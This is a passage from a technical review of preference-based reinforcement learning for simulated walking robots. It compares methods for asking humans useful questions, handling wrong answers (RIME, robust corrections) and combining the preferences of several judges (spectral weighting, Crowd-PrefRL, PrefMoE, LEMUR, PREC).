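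Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and SURF on six tasks: walking and running for the Walker and the Quadruped, running for the Cheetah, and standing up for a humanoid. Over five runs, QPA did clearly better than both on every task with the same number of error-free answers. On some tasks, the recent questions or the recent training data alone gave only part of the gain that they gave together.

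On the Quadruped, QPA at first learned faster than SAC did from the true reward, then stopped improving once the questions ran out. When the team gave it more answers and spread them throughout training, the robot ended up running faster than with the true reward. QPA probably led early because a learned reward can give credit to the steps leading up to a good movement, an explanation the 2017 team also suggested for its robots. The later stall is a drawback of QPA's approach, because a reward model that is accurate only around the current policy needs new answers whenever the policy changes.

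### Three policies instead of one

Asking only about current behaviour has another drawback. If the Walker has learned to shuffle, all its recent clips show shuffling, so the judge can say which shuffle is better but not that a stride would be better still.

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, deal with this by training three policies at once. (Riad Akrour also worked on the 2011 maze robot.) One policy, the *anchor*, simply maximises the learned reward, as QPA's would. The other two maximise

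reward = learned reward + 0.25 × log q

Here q is the probability that a classifier, given a state, assigns to the policy that produced it. If the classifier can't distinguish the three policies, q is 1/3 and log q is −1.1. If it assigns 90% probability to the right policy, log q is −0.1. A policy therefore gains by moving in a way that the other two don't.

A Walker can be different just by lying on its back, so the extra term applies only while a policy earns at least 90% of the anchor's learned reward. After each batch of answers, the two explorers restart as copies of the anchor, and the extra term stays off for 5,000 time steps while all three policies adapt to the new reward. The judge then compares clips from all three, and a single reward model learns from the answers.

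The clearest illustration is a maze in which a point must reach a goal. QPA and PB² began with the same four answers and learned similar rewards, which favoured the wrong corner. After 20 answers, QPA was still in that corner. One of PB²'s three policies had found the right route, and once the judge preferred its clips, the other two took that route too.

Driss and colleagues tested PB² on DeepMind's robots with 100 comparisons for the Cheetah and for the walking Walker, 250 for the running Walker and 1,000 for the Quadruped, with ten runs each. When the teacher made no mistakes, PB² and QPA did about equally well, so the two extra policies helped little on these tasks.

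The picture changed when the teacher could no longer tell similar clips apart. In the hardest setting, it answered at random whenever the clips' true rewards differed by less than 10% of the larger one. Between clips worth 40 and 37 it tossed a coin, and between clips worth 40 and 30 it was always right. (Driss and colleagues name B-Pref's Equal teacher as their model, but that teacher declares a tie, whereas a coin toss picks the worse clip about half the time.) These were the returns on the walking Walker, with 100 comparisons:

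| Method | Approximate return |
|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 350 |
| QPA | 400 |
| PB² | 750 |

PB² avoids many wrong answers rather than correcting them, because clips from policies that move differently are less likely to have nearly equal rewards. This is a large gain for a realistic kind of error, though whether a comparison is answered at random depends on the true reward, and a person might find two clips hard to compare for other reasons.

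Driss and colleagues also tried keeping several policies but replacing the classifier with a separate reward model for each policy. The policies ended up behaving much alike, and the results were about the same as QPA's. This suggests that reward models trained on the same answers agree too soon, which would weaken the case for RUNE's bonus and might help explain why choosing clips by disagreement has so often failed to help.

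Training three policies takes more computing than training one, and with more policies there would be too few answers for each. On the Walker, three or four policies worked best with ten questions per batch. Driss and colleagues published the work in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

### Which gains have other researchers reproduced?

Most of the evidence about how well a method works comes from teams proposing newer ones. They rerun the older method as a baseline, usually from its published code, and have little reason to spend time tuning it. These reruns are still a useful check, since a real gain should appear even without careful tuning.

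PEBBLE did better than Preference PPO on most tasks in the B-Pref benchmark, but the two papers behind PEBBLE and B-Pref share authors. Independent researchers have at least shown that the method works. In runs by Bai and colleagues, PEBBLE reached 70% of the return obtained with the true reward, using far fewer comparisons than the original 1,400. Bai and colleagues also taught the Hopper a backflip from 50 human answers, the same number PEBBLE had used. They used STAR, which builds on PEBBLE, so this result is stronger evidence that 50 answers can be enough than that PEBBLE's specific method works.

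Park and colleagues found that SURF did much better than PEBBLE on the Walker, the Cheetah and the Quadruped, but Bai and colleagues found that it did much worse on the same three robots with similar comparison budgets. The difference may be due to chance, since each robot had five runs, or to SURF's confidence threshold, which needs tuning. SURF's cropping has fared better than its pseudo-labels. Hu and colleagues adopted cropping for QPA and found that it helped on most tasks.

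Driss and colleagues reran RUNE with 4 to 20 answers on two tasks that don't involve walking, the maze and a simpler one in which a point crosses an open square. PEBBLE had the higher average return in six of the eight comparisons. The runs varied too much to prove that RUNE is worse, but they give no evidence that it is better.

QPA kept a narrow lead over PEBBLE in one walking test, scoring 400 to 350 on the Walker when the teacher answered at random. On the maze and the open square, QPA did worse than PEBBLE with the fewest comparisons and better with the most. This fits the concern about getting stuck, because when there are very few answers, an early mistake about the reward determines which clips the teacher sees next.

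Meta-Reward-Net beat PEBBLE by 78% to 70% in the STAR paper, but Fengshuo Bai and Yaodong Yang worked on both Meta-Reward-Net and STAR, so this was not an independent test. The evidence for STAR and PB² also comes from the researchers who proposed them. Neither paper includes the other's method, and Bai and colleagues didn't test QPA, so the published scores don't show whether STAR or PB² would get a Walker further with 100 answers.

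## What happens when some answers are wrong?

In the B-Pref benchmark, reversing one answer in ten was often enough to make PEBBLE and Preference PPO do badly. The reward model may fit the wrong answers when it has only a few hundred comparisons to train on. If it had unlimited comparisons, such random mistakes would mostly shrink the differences between clips' scores.

### How random errors change the scores

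Suppose one clip shows a Walker striding and the other shows it lying on the floor. A judge who never errs always picks the stride, so training keeps widening the gap between the two scores. Now suppose the judge presses the wrong key with probability e, whatever the clips show. If the reward model gives the stride a probability P of winning, the average loss over many such answers is

average loss = −(1 − e) log P − e log(1 − P)

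Each right answer widens the gap with a push of 1 − P, and each wrong answer narrows it with a push of P. The pushes balance when (1 − e)(1 − P) = eP, which means P = 1 − e. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap then stops growing at

gap = log((1 − e) / e)

When some answers are wrong, the gap in predicted total reward between the better and worse clip settles at the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. That is 2.20 at an error rate of 10%, 0.85 at 30% and 0.41 at 40%. At 10%, the gap settles at 2.20 because nine right answers push it up by 0.1 each and one wrong answer pushes it down by 0.9, which cancels them out.

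For less obvious pairs, let p be the probability that the judge would pick the first clip without key-press errors. With an error rate of e, that probability becomes e + (1 − 2e)p. If e is below one half, the new probability is above one half whenever p is, so unlimited answers would still show which clip is better. But the errors shrink large gaps in reward between clips more than small ones. At an error rate of 10%, a gap of 1 becomes 0.78, while a gap of 10 becomes 2.20. The learned reward therefore understates how much worse a fall is than a clumsy step, and rescaling all the rewards doesn't correct this.

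Real learners have few answers, so chance matters too. In 100 clear comparisons, right answers outnumber wrong ones by about 40 at an error rate of 30% and by about 20 at 40%. Chance typically moves that lead by 9 or 10 at either rate. A learner therefore needs about four and a half times as many answers at 40% as at 30% for the lead to stand out equally well from chance variation.

A network can also memorise wrong answers. A typical reward model with three layers of 256 units has about 140,000 weights, enough to fit 500 answers exactly, including 150 wrong ones. Those wrong answers then affect the scores of similar poses in other clips.

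### Correcting for a known error rate

If the error rate is known, the formula for the judge's answer can include it:

P′ = (1 − e) × P + e × (1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e) × P

Training then uses P′ instead of P in the loss. For the stride and the fall, P′ should still settle at 1 − e, but it now reaches that value when P is 1, so errors no longer limit the gap.

The 2017 allowance for 10% careless answers is the same correction with e = 0.05, because careless answers are treated as random, and half of random answers are wrong on average.

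Like that allowance, the correction mainly reduces the influence of answers that contradict a confident prediction. If the model predicts that either clip is equally likely to be preferred, an error rate of 10% only lowers an answer's influence from 0.5 to 0.4.

The error rate e is hard to know and may differ from pair to pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), a paper on language models, warns that methods relying on estimated error rates can be brittle.

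*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) gives every answer its own correction instead. The method adds a number δ to the gap between the chosen clip's score and the other's, and adds a penalty of λ × |δ| to the training loss. When an answer strongly contradicts the reward model, a large δ raises the loss less than changing the scores to fit the answer would. The best δ has a simple formula, which implies that no answer can push the scores by more than λ.

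### Which errors do the most harm?

Wrongly preferring a clip with a reward of 40 to one with 40.2 does the policy little harm, but preferring a clip with a reward of 5 to one with 40 teaches the reward model to favour falling. When two clips with similar rewards are also nearly identical, the error partly cancels out, because training raises the scores of the poses in one clip and lowers the scores of almost the same poses in the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, errors are also expected to be frequent on near-ties and rare on clear cases.

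Bukharin and colleagues tested errors on clear cases using versions of HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper in another physics engine, PyBullet. Their program sorted each group of comparisons by the difference in true reward and reversed the clearest ones. These are the returns as a share of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over ten runs:

| Share of answers reversed, clearest first | HalfCheetah, ordinary loss | HalfCheetah, with δ | Ant, ordinary loss | Ant, with δ |
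|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

In the last row, the judge was wrong about all the clearest pairs, so the reward model had consistent evidence for the wrong behaviour. The policy still failed with the δ correction, which assumes that errors are rare. With a teacher like Stoc, which errs mostly on near-ties, the ordinary loss still scored 0.79 on HalfCheetah and 0.53 on Ant in the noisiest setting. The share of wrong answers may have differed between these tests, so they don't measure exactly how much worse clear errors are than errors on near-ties.

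### How RIME filters and flips answers

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tries to identify the wrong answers during training. It relies on earlier findings that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise errors, so a wrong answer should have an unusually high loss until the network memorises it. RIME adds the following steps to PEBBLE.

1. **Warm start.** While the robot explores, before any comparisons, the reward model learns to predict PEBBLE's novelty reward. PEBBLE keeps only the policy from this phase, but RIME also keeps the reward model and the Q-network.
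2. **Scoring the answers.** After each batch of comparisons, RIME calculates −log of the probability that the reward model gives to each of the judge's answers. This is the ordinary loss.
3. **Filtering.** RIME trusts answers whose loss is below a moving threshold.
4. **Flipping.** If the loss is above 6.9, the model gives the judge's answer less than one chance in a thousand. RIME reverses that answer and trains on the reversed version.
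5. **Refitting.** The reward model trains on the trusted and the reversed answers. RIME leaves out the answers in between, but tests them again at the next update.

The threshold is

threshold = −log ρ + 0.5ρ + β × s

Here ρ is the largest loss among the answers used in the last update, and s is the standard deviation of the losses. If right answers have a loss of at most 0.1, the model gives each at least a 90% chance. A reversed answer then has at most a 10% chance and a loss of at least 2.35, which is the sum of the first two terms. The last term makes the filter more lenient early on, when unfamiliar movement can give right answers a high loss, and β falls from 3 to 1 during training. On the Walker the threshold settled at 0.97, so RIME ended up dropping answers the model gave less than a 38% chance.

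The method uses a warm start because a filter that relies on a poor reward model may discard correct answers, which makes the model worse. Cheng and colleagues tested the parts separately on the Walker with 30% of the answers wrong. PEBBLE alone reached a return of 431. Adding only the warm start raised it to 483, adding only filtering and flipping raised it to 457, and adding all three raised it to 741. With 10% of the answers wrong, filtering and flipping without the warm start reached 688, lower than the 749 that PEBBLE reached alone.

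They tried other remedies on the Walker with 30% of the answers wrong. Softening the answers gave 425, no better than PEBBLE. Dropping a growing share of the answers with the highest losses gave 572. They didn't test the corrected formula with a known error rate, though it would have been a natural comparison.

### Does RIME make the robots walk better?

Across five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs at each, RIME averaged 838 on the Walker, compared with 692 for PEBBLE, and 416 on the Quadruped, compared with 209. On the Cheetah, RIME averaged 602 and PEBBLE 605. SURF, RUNE and Meta-Reward-Net all did worse than PEBBLE on every robot, so wrong answers seem to do more harm to methods designed to need fewer answers.

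Li and colleagues later reran RIME and PEBBLE. The table shows their results next to those of Cheng and colleagues, with random errors and five runs per result. Each cell gives RIME's return, then PEBBLE's.

| Robot and number of answers | Study | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | Cheng | 909 / 749 | 806 / 490 | 493 / 230 | not compared |
| Walker, 1,000 | Li | 848 / 864 | 633 / 563 | 363 / 535 | 120 / 127 |
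| Cheetah, 1,000 | Li | 652 / 635 | 555 / 584 | 473 / 466 | 309 / 234 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | Cheng | 484 / 292 | 400 / 171 | 117 / 125 | not compared |
| Quadruped, 4,000 | Li | 575 / 268 | 328 / 175 | 313 / 130 | 102 / 98 |

Li and colleagues' rerun reproduced RIME's advantage on the Quadruped but not on the Walker. With 1,000 answers, 30% of them wrong, Cheng and colleagues measured 741 for RIME and 431 for PEBBLE on the Walker, while Li and colleagues measured 363 for RIME and 535 for PEBBLE. Individual runs varied widely in both studies, so five runs may be too few to show which method is better.

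Cheng and colleagues found that RIME also outscored PEBBLE on the Walker, 959 to 877, when the teacher made no mistakes. Some of RIME's gain there is therefore unrelated to wrong answers and probably comes from the warm start.

Extra answers helped much less when more of them were wrong. At an error rate of 30%, doubling the answers from 500 to 1,000 raised RIME's return on the Walker from 493 to 741. At 40%, going from 1,000 to 10,000 raised it only from 498 to 555. Ten times as many answers should more than make up for the higher error rate, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. The filter may be part of the problem. If the score gaps stop growing at 0.41, a wrong answer to a clear comparison has a loss of 0.92 and a right one 0.51. Both are below the threshold of 0.97, so the filter would keep both.

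### Newer ways to handle wrong answers

Another kind of filter discards a fixed share of the answers. If 10% are expected to be wrong, for example, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) fits the reward model to the 90% that the model can match best. However, a single reward model used to select its own training data can reinforce its own errors.

Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, train three reward models that choose answers for one another, a method called *tri-teaching*. In each batch, the first model picks the 60% of answers with the lowest loss for the second to train on. The second chooses for the third, and the third for the first. The policy also starts by copying one to three expert demonstrations and keeps imitating them during training.

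TREND reached success rates of up to 90% with 40% of the answers wrong, but only on robot-arm tasks. It also uses demonstrations, which would be hard to provide for walking robots because people can't easily set a Walker's torques by hand. Each of its models keeps 60% of the answers, which suits an error rate of 40% best. If only 10% are wrong, each model discards at least a third of the right answers.

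*Integrating task objectives for improved performance of preference-based reinforcement learning* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes *self-teacher learning*, in which a program adds its own comparisons to the judge's. The researchers write a simple measure of success for each task, and the program uses it to sort whole runs into good and bad. It then pairs a clip from a good run with one from a bad run and always prefers the clip from the good run. Training begins with only the judge's answers, then uses both kinds, and ends with only the program's.

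Combining this method with Meta-Reward-Net gave better results than the other preference-based methods on the Cheetah and the Quadruped, but not on the Walker. The researchers also report that the combination performed better than Meta-Reward-Net alone when 10% or 20% of the judge's answers were wrong.

The success measure gives the learner much of what the judge would otherwise have to teach, because these robots have to maintain a particular speed to succeed, and their true reward is mostly for doing the same. The program can also make its own mistakes. A Walker may take several good strides before it falls, and if the run counts as bad, the program will prefer almost any clip from a good run to those strides.

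Yang and colleagues' offline method has no filter, but its performance on the Walker stayed largely stable until 20% of the answers were wrong. It learns how movements lead to one another before it uses any comparisons, so it may depend less on each answer.

### Do people make random mistakes?

Li and colleagues tested errors that depend on what the clips show or on what the reward model has learned. In each row below, 30% of the answers are wrong, and each cell gives RIME's return followed by PEBBLE's.

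| Where the errors fall | Walker | Cheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| at random | 363 / 535 | 473 / 466 | 313 / 130 |
| mostly on similar clips | 517 / 361 | 381 / 399 | 214 / 136 |
| mostly where the clips' torques differ greatly | 625 / 209 | 440 / 307 | 216 / 127 |
| where the reward model is least sure | 498 / 280 | 182 / 322 | 195 / 146 |

Every patterned kind of error hurt RIME less than random errors did on the Walker, but more on the other two robots. A method's results with random errors are therefore a poor guide to how well it will work with other kinds. RIME still did better than PEBBLE in nine of the twelve cases, so a filter designed for random errors can help with patterned ones.

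Its worst result was on the Cheetah, when the errors were in pairs where the reward model's predictions were least certain. The model may be uncertain about a pair only because it hasn't yet learned what distinguishes the clips, so a wrong answer may do harm even when the pair looks like a near-tie. A filter can't catch a wrong answer on such a pair because the model makes no firm prediction that the answer could contradict.

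A consistent bias is even harder to handle. A judge who always mistakes a forward lean for speed gives answers that agree with one another. The reward model learns to predict them, their loss falls, and RIME keeps them as training data. It may even discard the occasional correct answer. Collecting more answers from the same judge only makes the model more confident in the wrong reward.

Cheng and colleagues also collected answers from five students with no background in robotics. Each student compared clips of the Hopper for both RIME and PEBBLE. They knew only that the goal was a backflip, not which method had produced each clip. RIME learned repeated backflips from 100 answers and did much better than PEBBLE, even though nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with the hand-written backflip reward from 2017.

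If those disagreements had been random errors, 100 answers would probably have been too few. But many may have been near-ties, and some may not have been errors, since the formula has no term for a clean landing, which a student may well have cared about.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted RIME's filter to a fixed set of answers from 100 crowd workers, who had compared recorded clips of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The filter raised the average score on the D4RL scale from 60.7 to 67.3. A reward model that reads the whole clip instead of scoring each step separately reached 77.4 without any filter. It scored lower than the filtered model only when the researchers reversed a further 20% to 30% of the answers at random. Some apparent human errors may therefore be sensible judgments about the whole clip that a step-by-step reward model can't represent.

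## How can the preferences of several people be combined?

When two people disagree about a pair of clips, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want the robot to move in different ways. Collecting more answers helps with mistakes, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out, but it doesn't settle a difference in taste.

A learner can combine the preferences of several judges at three points. It can merge their answers about each pair of clips into one answer, then learn as if there were a single judge. It can combine their preferences into one reward and train one policy on it. Or it can keep several policies and let people choose between them.

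Suppose one judge likes a fast Cheetah and another likes a calm one, and they would score three gaits like this:

| Gait | Likes speed | Likes calm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Jog | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Creep | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The two judges give opposite answers about every pair of gaits. If a reward model trains on all their answers together, its best prediction for each pair is 50-50, so it gives all three gaits the same score. It can still learn that both judges dislike falling, but it learns nothing about speed. If a third judge who likes speed is added and the majority decides each comparison, the robot learns to sprint, and the other judge's preference for calm has no effect on the gait.

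Averaging the two judges' rewards favours the jog. But if each judge gave the jog only 4, the average would favour the sprint and the creep, and the policy would please one judge and displease the other. With several policies, both judges can have the gait they want, though someone still has to decide which policy a shared robot should run.

### Working out whom to trust

If the judges do want the same thing, the simplest way to merge their answers is a majority vote. This works less well when one judge is much better than the rest. Suppose judge A picks the better clip 90% of the time, judges B and C pick it 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right in three cases:

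- All three are right: 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324
- A and exactly one of the others are right: 0.9 × 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432
- B and C are right and A is wrong: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

These add up to 0.792, so the majority is right 79% of the time, while A alone is right 90% of the time. But it is hard to tell which judge is A when nobody has the correct answers.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) showed how to do this from how often the judges agree. A judge's answer counts as +1 for picking the first clip and −1 for picking the second. If each clip is equally likely to be the better one, and no judge favours one side of the screen, the covariance of two judges' answers is twice their rate of agreement, minus 1. A and B agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time, so their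 covariance is 0.16. B and C agree 52% of the time, so their covariance is 0.04.

Now define a judge's skill as twice their accuracy minus 1, so that a coin-tosser has a skill of 0 and a perfect judge has a skill of 1. A's skill is 0.8, and B and C have 0.2 each. With independent mistakes, the covariance of any two judges is the product of their skills:

covariance of A and B = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

The judges' skills can also be calculated from their covariances. Multiplying A's covariances with B and C and dividing by the covariance of B and C gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which is A's skill squared. With more judges there are more such equations than unknowns, and the *spectral method* solves them together. It puts the covariances in a table and takes the table's leading eigenvector, which lists one number per judge, proportional to that judge's skill. It then uses these numbers as weights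 in a vote. The method assumes that most judges are better than chance, because a crowd that was always wrong would show the same pattern of agreement. *StackingNet*, a 2026 method for combining the answers of several AI models, uses the same formula.

The diagonal of the table holds each judge's covariance with themselves, which is 1 for everyone in this example, regardless of skill. Parisi and colleagues therefore discard the diagonal and estimate what it would be if it followed the same rule as the other entries, which gives each judge's skill squared. Here the estimates are 0.64, 0.04 and 0.04, and the resulting weights are 4:1:1. A outvotes B and C together, so the merged answer is right 90% of the time.

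With the 1s left in place, the eigenvector gives A, B and C weights of about 1 : 0.77 : 0.77. B and C can then outvote A, so the result is the same as a plain majority vote, 79%.

The error from leaving the diagonal uncorrected shrinks as the number of judges grows, because each new judge adds only one diagonal entry but many off-diagonal ones. With 15 judges, five of them right 85% of the time, five 72.5% and five 60%, the correct weights for the three groups are 1 : 0.64 : 0.29, and the uncorrected weights are 1 : 0.70 : 0.32. In simulations by Parisi and colleagues with 100 judges, leaving the diagonal uncorrected made the ranking of judges only slightly less accurate.

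### When agreement misleads

Even with the right diagonal, the method needs many comparisons when there are few judges. The chance error in a covariance is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. After 100 comparisons the error is 0.1, more than twice the covariance of 0.04 that the method has to measure between B and C. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 10,000 comparisons. A larger crowd also helps, because each judge's weight then depends on their agreement with many others.

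The weights are also an approximation that works best when judges are not far above chance. Suppose a judge who is right 90% of the time disagrees with five judges who are each right 60% of the time. The five win the vote because their total skill is 1.0 and the single judge's is 0.8. But the single judge is more likely to be right, by odds of 9 to 1.5⁵, or about 9 to 7.6. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do poorly when one judge is far better than the others.

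Shared mistakes are a more serious problem. Suppose B and C always give the same answer, perhaps because both mistake a forward lean for speed. Their covariance rises to 1, and solving the equations then gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C and only 58% for A. The merged answer always matches B and C and is right 60% of the time. Untrained people watching the same clips could easily share such a mistake.

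### Crowd-PrefRL

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, applied the spectral method to walking robots. Every judge compares every pair of clips, the program merges their answers into one answer per pair, and Preference PPO trains on the merged answers as usual. The paper describes taking the leading eigenvector of the covariance table but doesn't mention correcting the diagonal. That correction would matter more in the paper's smaller crowds.

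All the judges were programs. Each used the B-Pref teacher's formula with its own random settings for rationality, short-sightedness and accidental wrong answers. Most had error rates between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that Brown and colleagues found among people in 2019.

Chhan and colleagues first checked the merged answers without training on them. They created 100 random crowds with 7 judges, 100 with 11 and 100 with 15, and had them compare clips of the Walker. The spectral method made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of the crowds. The gain was mostly between 0 and 4 percentage points, and it was larger when the judges differed more in reliability. In nearly all crowds, the merged answers were also more accurate than the best judge's. This differs from the example with A, B and C, where the two weak judges add little.

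They then trained the Walker, the Quadruped and the Cheetah with two crowds of 15, chosen because the spectral method had an advantage of about 4 points with the first and almost none with the second. With the first crowd, the spectral method led to higher returns than a majority vote on all three robots, and its returns on the Walker and the Quadruped were close to those from error-free answers. With the second, the returns were closer together. Since 4 points is at the top of the usual range, the second crowd's results may better indicate the gain to expect with a typical crowd.

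Chhan and colleagues ran each version ten times and left out the two best and two worst runs, so their averages and error bars describe only the middle six. This makes training look steadier than it was. They didn't train a policy on the best judge's answers alone, so the evidence that a crowd beats its best member applies only to the labels, not to how well the robots walk.

The main practical limit is that every judge must compare every pair of clips. For 1,000 pairs, 15 judges give 15,000 answers, which take 12 to 21 hours in total at three to five seconds each. In the same time, the judges could compare up to 15,000 different pairs. Chhan and colleagues don't test which approach is better, but different pairs could well be more useful for a robot that needs to see many kinds of movement.

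Asking only useful questions would also make better use of a crowd's time. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) presents a method that estimates each trainer's reliability during training and requests feedback on the actions whose merit is most uncertain. This sped up learning in most of the tasks tested. But the trainers, again simulated, marked single actions right or wrong, and the tasks were simple games and blood-sugar control, where the learner also received an ordinary reward. The method counts the marks for each action in each state. A Walker's state is described by 17 numbers and almost never repeats exactly, so the method would need a way to share marks between similar states before it could help there.

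### A minority that disappears

The spectral method cannot easily distinguish a judge who wants something different from a bad judge, since both disagree with the majority. Chhan and colleagues tested whether one could at least tell from the weights that such judges exist. They used a version of the Hopper with two rewards, one for moving forward and one for height. Of 15 simulated judges, 11 preferred forward speed and 4 preferred height.

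To produce the clips, they trained a policy on the average of the two rewards and recorded 100 runs after 25,000 steps of training and another 100 after 100,000 steps. With the earlier clips, the judges' weights fell into two groups, with the minority below zero and the majority above. With the later clips, the two groups merged, because by then the Hopper's runs tended to score well on both rewards or badly on both, so both kinds of judge preferred the same runs.

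A test with 150 judges, 40 of whom preferred height, gave the same result. After 25,000 steps, a standard clustering method found two groups without being given the number of groups. When the program merged each group's answers separately, about 1% of the minority's merged answers were wrong and none of the majority's were. After 100,000 steps, the clustering method found one group.

In this test the minority disappeared because half of the training reward was for height, so training already favored what it wanted. In Crowd-PrefRL itself, the policy would train on merged answers that mostly follow the majority. It might then never jump high enough for anyone to show a preference for height, and the minority could disappear without getting what it wanted. It is safer to look for minorities early and to keep a record of who answered what.

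Merging the answers gives the minority no influence wherever the groups disagree. The spectral method can be worse for the minority than a majority vote, because a negative weight turns a person's vote for one clip into a vote for the other. The method is meant for crowds that share a goal, and Chhan and colleagues assume that at least a majority of the crowd shares one.

### Fitting one reward to different tastes

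The second option is to keep more of the disagreement until there is a reward to train on, for example by fitting a reward model to each judge and averaging the models. However, comparisons don't determine the scale of each model's rewards. Random errors also shrink the gap between the rewards for good and bad clips, so in a plain average a judge who errs 10% of the time has about 2.6 times as much influence as one who errs 30% of the time. This extra influence is reasonable if both judges want the same gait but unfair if they don't. Rescaling the rewards removes it but doesn't show how much each person cares.

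PrefMoE, the method that Yuan and colleagues developed, combines rewards inside a single model. It has four *experts*, networks that each give every step a reward, and a fifth network that looks at the whole clip and decides how much to trust each expert:

reward = g₁r₁ + g₂r₂ + g₃r₃ + g₄r₄

The weights g add up to 1. An extra term in the loss penalises uneven use of the experts, because without it one expert took over within 1,000 rounds of training.

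On the crowd workers' comparisons of recorded HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d movement, PrefMoE averaged 84.3 on the D4RL scale. The same model with one expert scored 77.4, and adding a second expert gave more than half of the improvement. The gain averaged 8.4 points on the medium-replay data and 3.8 on the medium-expert data, which is encouraging because the medium-replay data is the better test of a reward. When the researchers reversed a further 30% of the answers at random, the mixture kept 88% of its score and the single expert kept 74%.

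Yuan and colleagues attribute the gain to differences between the crowd workers. To test this, they took the same number of comparisons from 10, 25, 50 or all 100 of them. With 10 workers, a single expert did about as well as the mixture of four. With all 100, the single expert scored well below the mixture, whose own score had hardly changed. This is good evidence that the mixture's advantage doesn't come only from its larger network.

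However, the weights depend on the clip, not on who judged it. PrefMoE can learn to value balance in some clips and forward progress in others, and the researchers think two of its experts did roughly this on the Hopper. But if half the workers prefer the sprint and half prefer the creep, the model still gives each gait a single score, and its best prediction is 50-50. Everyone then gets the same policy, with no way to ask for the other gait.

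### A policy for each trade-off

*LEMUR* keeps the judges' preferences separate for longer. It fits a separate reward model to each judge's answers and trains six policies, each on a different mixture of the learned rewards. One mixture might give the reward of the judge who likes speed a weight of 0.8 and the other judge's 0.2, while another reverses those weights. All six policies learn from a shared store of movement, which the program relabels with both judges' latest rewards, as PEBBLE does with a single judge's. Each judge then picks the policy they like best.

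The researchers tested this on a Hopper and a Cheetah, mostly with two simulated judges. On the Cheetah, one judge gave speed a weight of 0.6 and low effort 0.4, and the other reversed the weights. LEMUR came closer than the other methods to the returns that the same six-policy learner reached with the judges' true rewards. Even with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it reached more than 90% of those returns. A policy trained on both judges' pooled answers made little progress, as did one trained on the average of their two learned rewards.

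Merging conflicting goals, which the researchers blame for those failures, doesn't fully explain them. Averaging the two Cheetah judges' preferences gives speed and low effort equal weight, which is a sensible reward for running. A more likely reason is that each method trained only one policy. Removing the shared store of movement from LEMUR's six policies hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried, so much of LEMUR's advantage seems to come from the policies learning from one another's movement.

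A fairer comparison is with PbMORL, an earlier method that also had six policies here but fitted one reward model to everyone's answers. Each set of policies was scored on how good its trade-offs were and how wide a range they covered. LEMUR scored 3.7 million to PbMORL's 2.3 million on the Hopper, but the two were about level on the Cheetah, at 48.6 and 49.0 million. Separate reward models therefore clearly improved this score only on the Hopper. On the Cheetah, LEMUR did find a better single compromise, scoring 4,886 to PbMORL's 3,313 on a measure that counts the less satisfied judge twice as heavily as the other.

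Training one policy per judge and averaging the weights of the two networks would take less computation, but the averaged network may not have a working gait even if both originals do. On the Cheetah, the network halfway between the two earned a return of only 820 by the first judge's standards, while networks one-fifth of the way from either end earned more than 2,300.

Two of the researchers also acted as judges, each comparing 200 pairs of Cheetah clips in under half an hour. One was the judge mentioned earlier, whose preference for calm movement had produced a low crouch. The other preferred fast running, and a policy trained only on those answers took long, bounding strides. LEMUR trained its set of policies on both judges' answers, and the researchers report that one policy balanced the two styles. The evidence is a series of pictures, with no measurements or ratings from other people,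 and both judges knew the method. The pictures show that a few hundred human answers can produce visibly different gaits, but not that either judge would have been happy with the compromise.

All the clips in this test came from the robot's exploration before training. In 2017, collecting every comparison at the start led to bizarre behaviour. This approach may have worked here because the exploration was varied and the goals were simple ones, like speed and effort.

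LEMUR loses less performance than the other methods when people want incompatible gaits, because its set of policies can include one for each person. But its main scores use the best return for each judge separately, possibly from different policies, so a set with a good fast gait, a good slow gait and nothing in between could still score well. Two people sharing one robot would still have to agree on a policy.

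### Sharing a policy with similar people

Training a separate reward model for each person also requires many answers from each person. LEMUR's standard test on the Cheetah used 3,900 comparisons per judge, though LEMUR also learned adequate policies from 260. PREC, the method in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, instead sorts people into a few groups and gives each group one reward model and one policy. It is meant for products such as exoskeletons, where a company may have to validate every policy before anyone can use it.

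PREC first trains a network on everyone's recorded clips, without the labels, to predict how the robot's state will change. Each group's reward model builds on this network, so it doesn't have to learn about movement from the few labels alone. PREC then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their labels and retraining each model mainly on its own group's labels. Everyone else's labels count for 5%, which keeps a very small group's model from overfitting.

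This doesn't require many labels from each person. If one group's model gives each of a person's 50 labels a probability of 0.7, and another group's model gives each 0.6, the full set of labels is about 2,200 times as likely under the first model, since (0.7 / 0.6)⁵⁰ ≈ 2,200. The labels in these tests rated single clips as good or bad, but comparisons should work the same way, because the Bradley-Terry model also gives each answer a probability.

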